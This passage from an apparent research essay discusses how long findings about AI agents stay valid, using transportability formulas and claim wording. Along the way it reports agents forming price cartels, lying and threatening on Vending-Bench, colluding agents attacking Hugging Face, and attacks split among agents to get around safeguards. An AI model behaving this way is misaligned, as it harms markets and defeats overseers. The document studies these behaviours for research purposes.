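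Deleting the full logs after a fixed period protects people better, but it prevents anyone from applying a new measure to the old waves. This matters less for GovSim, where a table of each agent's monthly catch is enough to calculate either version of over-usage and contains nothing private. But a study of how agents persuade each other needs the text of their messages, so its researchers have to choose between keeping sensitive logs and giving up some later re-analyses.

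## Stating what a finding says about later agents

Even a study repeated every few months describes only the agents that existed when researchers ran it, but most readers want to know about the agents they will deal with next. To apply a result to those agents, readers must assume that some things will stay the same. Social scientists disagree about whether anyone can justify such an assumption, and their dispute applies to AI agents too.

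### The dispute over temporal validity

In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) makes the pessimistic case. He starts with the usual conditions for using a job training programme's results in one town to estimate its effect in another, without a theory of how the programme works. People with the same measured characteristics must respond alike in both towns, and every combination of characteristics in the second town must also occur in the first. If both conditions hold, a researcher can re-weight the first town's results to match the second town's population.

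The second condition fails when the target is the future, because new characteristics keep appearing that no earlier study could have included. Munger's example is government censorship, which used to secure favourable media coverage for a regime. Studies from before camera phones could not show how phones would change that effect, however much data they had. He concludes that researchers need theory to judge which past conditions are similar enough to the new ones.

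In a later article, Munger reduces the problem to three steps: applying a finding elsewhere requires knowledge of the target, the target of a prediction lies in the future, and nobody has knowledge of the future. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) quotes and disputes this argument.

Jang and colleagues reply that all causal claims need strong assumptions, even those about the present. Even in a randomised experiment, researchers normally assume that treating one person does not affect another's outcome. They accept such assumptions when they understand the mechanism, just as people expect a light switch to work tomorrow because they know how switches work. Much social change is also adaptation, which researchers can study. The economist Robert Lucas argued that old statistical relationships fail largely because people learn and respond to incentives,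 so someone who knows the incentives may foresee part of the change.

The light-switch argument works well for some agent behaviour. Researchers can read an agent's instruction file, delete a line and run the same agent hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a person. If the mechanism behind a behaviour is in the scaffold, they can reasonably forecast what later agents will do. For example, Moltbook agents check the site at regular intervals because a scheduler wakes them, and a new model will not change that while the owner keeps the scheduler running.

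The argument is much weaker for behaviour that comes from the model's weights, because a provider can replace them all at once. Lucas's point about incentives helps little here. Sellers' incentives may explain how existing agents respond to a new rival, but the next model's behaviour also depends on what its developer rewards in training, which outsiders rarely know. As Jang and colleagues point out, findings about the present need assumptions too, and interacting agents routinely violate the assumption that treating one does not affect another. This is a reason to be more careful about present findings, but it does not support forecasts.

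In *I still don't think you need to vacuum every week*, Munger distinguishes *contained* experiments, which should give the same result when others repeat them, from *uncontained* ones, whose results vary with time and place. One of his criteria is how quickly researchers can experiment compared with how quickly the phenomenon changes. By this criterion, a four-hour test of a fixed snapshot is well contained, at least until the provider withdraws the model. An eight-month study of Moltbook is not, so its results need more support before anyone applies them to later agents.

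### Re-weighting old results

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, specify when a result can be carried, or *transported*, from one population to another. In their simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles estimates a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

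P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the researchers set the treatment to x, and z is the age group. P is the probability distribution in Los Angeles, and P\* is the one in New York. The formula weights the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the weighted results.

For interacting agents, z can be the type of pairing. In the earlier example, two A agents cooperate in 90% of their meetings, an A and a B in 50%, and two B agents in 30%. If A and B each make up half of a new population and meet at random, the predicted cooperation rate is

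0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.55

Nobody needs to have observed a population with that mix. To predict the effect of a new platform rule, a researcher would replace the cooperation rates with the change that the rule causes in each pairing.

The prediction is right only if each pairing behaves the same way in the new population, and Pearl and Bareinboim show how a poor choice of z can break this assumption. Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and skill matters only because it indicates age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age and may respond differently to the treatment. Re-weighting by skill would then give the wrong answer. Researchers cannot detect this problem from the recorded data, so they have to know why the cities differ.

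A developer's name is also a poor choice of z for agents. "Claude agents" in February and September run on different snapshots, so weighting by developer could mislead even if the researcher knew every developer's exact share. Classifying agents by snapshot and scaffold is safer, but it creates more kinds of agent that no study has observed.

Munger thinks the conditions that Pearl and Bareinboim set are too strict to be useful, though he sees promise in their framework. The evidence he reviews from studies of people is mixed. One set of ten experiments covered 508,000 households, yet the error in predicting the effect at other sites was about ten times the estimate's standard error. Census data on family size gave better results. Models that used more than 50 combinations of country and year could generally predict the effect in the others without bias. Even those models would fail in a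 country that introduced a strict two-child limit, because the limit would override the effect they had estimated.

These results support the earlier advice to test more model versions before running more episodes. Most studies of agents include fewer than ten versions, so they resemble the household experiments more than the census data. But agent researchers can use private copies of a platform to test directly whether the pair rates stay the same when the mix of agents changes.

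### When a new kind of agent arrives

The formula cannot give a prediction for a kind of agent that nobody has observed. Suppose an unknown kind, C, makes up 20% of the population, and A and B make up 40% each. Meetings without a C agent are 64% of the total and contribute

0.9 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.352

to the cooperation rate. The remaining 36% of meetings involve C and could all succeed or all fail, so the data support only a range from 0.352 to 0.712. Observing more meetings between A and B would not narrow it. A researcher can narrow it by assuming something about C.

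| Assumption about C | Predicted cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.352 to 0.712 |
| Every pairing with C cooperates at a rate between 30% and 90%, the extremes seen so far | 0.460 to 0.676 |
| Each of C's rates is within ten points of A's corresponding rate | 0.576 to 0.648 |
| C behaves exactly like A | 0.612 |
| C behaves exactly like B | 0.492 |

A researcher who assumed that C was close to A, perhaps because the same company makes both, would publish a narrow range. If C behaved like B instead, the true rate would be well below that range. The table shows how much of a forecast's precision comes from the assumption and how much from the data.

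*Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* gives a more formal version of this approach for studies of people. It bounds how uncertain an estimated effect becomes over time, using a measure of how much the past and future populations differ, so the two do not have to overlap completely. In its empirical example, effects varied over time by more than their reported statistical uncertainty would suggest. Confidence intervals from one wave of an agent study are too narrow in the same way, because they leave out differences between model versions.

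Even the widest range in the table depends on A and B continuing to treat each other as before. If reading C's posts made them less cooperative with each other, the rate could fall below 0.352.

Testing C is usually better than arguing about which assumption is right. Meetings between C and either A or B make up 32% of the total, and meetings between two C agents make up 4%. Observing 200 meetings of C with A and 200 of C with B would therefore reduce the range from 0.36 to 0.04, plus a sampling error of less than 0.02 in either direction. A researcher could do this within days of a new model's release, long before it reached 20% of the population.

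### When a finding changes the agents

Ordinary drift would happen even if nobody studied the agents, because companies release new models and owners lose interest. *Feedback*, by contrast, is a change caused by the finding itself or by public records of the behaviour it describes, and it can end that behaviour or help it spread.

Developers can train against a failure that researchers have reported, as may have happened with price collusion on Vending-Bench. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its models' lying, cartels and threats there to business-specific training and to training meant to help agents resist hostile agents. It also reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often.

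Still, Anthropic's explanation would also account for why Opus 4.8 sent far more money to fraudulent wholesalers than Opus 4.7, since a model with less training in resisting hostile agents should be easier to cheat. But Anderson does not say whether published results prompted the change in training. If they did, the improvement did not last, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 later colluded more.

Developers may also improve a published score without fixing the problem it measures. Jang and colleagues cite research on hospitals that published their surgical death rates. Sicker patients appear to have fared worse, partly because hospitals could improve their figures by treating healthier ones. The team also notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to adapt their models to well-known benchmarks. If a developer trained agents not to send emails proposing a minimum price, a count of those emails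 would fall even if the agents kept matching prices through a public listings board, as agents did in Anthropic's experiments.

Records of an incident can have the opposite effect if later models train on them. Anderson thinks the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face will almost certainly appear in future training data, and notes that some OpenAI models encountered the attacking agents during their own training. He does not expect this to have a large effect, but suggests that repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency of each new generation to form such groups. The hypothesis is reasonable, but he offers no measurements to support it.

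Agents can also react to one another within hours, without any new training. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly they influenced one another. An agent with web search could find a published study of a successful exploit and copy the method.

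Researchers can separate some kinds of feedback from drift by publishing half of their test scenarios and keeping the other half private. Suppose agents collude in 60% of games in both halves before publication, and a later model colludes in 20% of the published scenarios and 45% of the private ones. The extra 25-point fall in the published scenarios suggests that the developer trained on them or that the model recognised them. The 15-point fall common to both halves could be drift, but it could also be a general fix that the study prompted, and researchers would need the developer's records to tell which. The private half also becomes less useful over time, because running it on a hosted model sends the scenarios to the provider.

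### Writing a claim that can expire

Few researchers who test agents focus on how long their evidence will last. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on temporal validity. These counts measure the amount of published work on each topic, not its quality. Mirto and colleagues recommend refreshing evidence after deployment because an agent's behaviour can drift with its memory, updates and workflows. A carefully worded claim would help readers decide when that is necessary.

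The claim "AI agents form cartels" is too broad because it doesn't specify the agents, dates or conditions. The table shows how a researcher could have stated the Vending-Bench finding at the end of July 2026.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Agents and dates | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 took part in price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena results published from February to July 2026 |
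| Proposed mechanism | The prompt rewards only the final bank balance, and the models' training leads them to pursue it aggressively |
| Conditions | A few agents sell similar goods, can email each other and face no stated penalty for fixing prices |
| Changes that would void it | The prompt forbids price agreements, the market punishes them, or the sellers can no longer email each other |
| Prediction | The next Claude model will join a price agreement in at least half of its games under these conditions |

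The prediction matched the September results poorly. Opus 5.5 formed no cartels in four games, which would happen about one time in 16 if its true rate were one half. It also faced new opponents, neither of which colluded, and this might explain the result. The result still counts as evidence against the claim, because the claim does not mention opponents.

Opponents probably affect whether a model colludes, since GPT-5.5 colluded in one set of games and refused in another. A researcher who believes this should add the opponents to the claim's conditions before the next round. Otherwise, the researcher can add a condition after each failed prediction, until the claim covers only the games already played. For the same reason, if a claim includes a prediction about the next model, that model's release is not a reason to drop the claim.

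The proposed mechanism needs its own prediction, and Munger recommends predictions that would distinguish between competing explanations. If aggressive business training causes collusion, a model trained without it should collude less under the same prompt. If the prompt's emphasis on profit is the main cause, changing the prompt should affect collusion more than changing the training. Opus 4.8 colluded less, which fits the training explanation, but other differences between the models could also have caused this.

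Claims about the direction of an effect often stay true longer than claims about its size. "Sellers collude more when they have a private channel" could hold for models whose collusion rates differ widely. To support it, a researcher would need to find the same direction in a varied set of agents and assume that later agents fall within the range of those tested. That assumption can fail. In Vaid's experiments, agents on three OpenAI models mostly copied an accepted cheat, while agents on Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

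Saying where a claim stops also helps. Reid and colleagues briefly note that their framework concerns agents built on language models and that they do not claim it applies to other kinds. In the cartel example, a similar sentence could exclude markets with human sellers, which Vending-Bench does not test.

### Showing that something can happen

Some findings are useful without a prediction about later agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that remains true whatever later models do. One well-documented case is enough to refute the belief that agents could not do such a thing, and it gives engineers a specific weakness to look for.

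Jang and colleagues defend this use of findings with an example from the social scientist Herbert Simon. Germ theory amounts to the advice to look for a microorganism when one encounters a disease, which is useful even though many diseases have no such cause. Advice to check whether competing agents are coordinating their prices can be useful in the same way, even if most new models do not collude.

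A claim that something can happen gives almost no information about how often it happens. If one of ten test runs ends in a cartel, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. For an incident on a live system, researchers often don't even know the number of runs, because nobody has counted the similar occasions when nothing went wrong.

Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than their individual members, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others. He discusses three incidents: the Hugging Face attack, an attempt by Mythos 5 agents to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a hacking campaign that divided its work among Claude agents to get around safeguards. He acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident gives mixed evidence for his argument, since those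 agents kept to a modest goal connected with their evaluation. All three incidents became known because they were alarming, so they can show that such groups form, but not what goals most groups will tend to have.

A low rate can still produce many incidents. An agent that proposes a cartel in one of every 10,000 negotiations would do so about 100 times a day on a platform with a million daily negotiations. Researchers should therefore report the number of opportunities as well as the rate.

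Showing that a behaviour has become rare takes far more runs than showing that it is possible. Opus 5.5 formed no cartel in its four games, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 53%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 games without a cartel.

### Dismissing a warning because the model is old

A warning about an old model can still apply to later ones, even though agents change quickly. In late May 2026, the cartel reported in February could have looked like a problem that Anthropic had largely solved, but it returned with the next two Claude models that Andon Labs tested.

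Researchers sometimes warn about a risk before agents exhibit it. Anderson cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that none of their members had. He also cites *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which had already described attacks divided among several agents when the hacking campaign that used Claude became public. These examples show that a warning can become more relevant as models improve, but not how often such warnings are right, because Anderson chose ones that later incidents bore out.

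A new model is a good reason to repeat the test that produced the warning. Researchers can set the warning aside if the new model passes under the original conditions in enough runs, or if they show that the mechanism behind the behaviour is gone. Reassuring findings also need retesting. Reid and colleagues note that some methods of overseeing agents depend on properties of current models that may not persist, so a company should check those properties again before it applies the methods to a new model. Low-effort precautions, such as a line in a seller agent's prompt that forbids price agreements, are worth keeping until someone repeats the relevant test.
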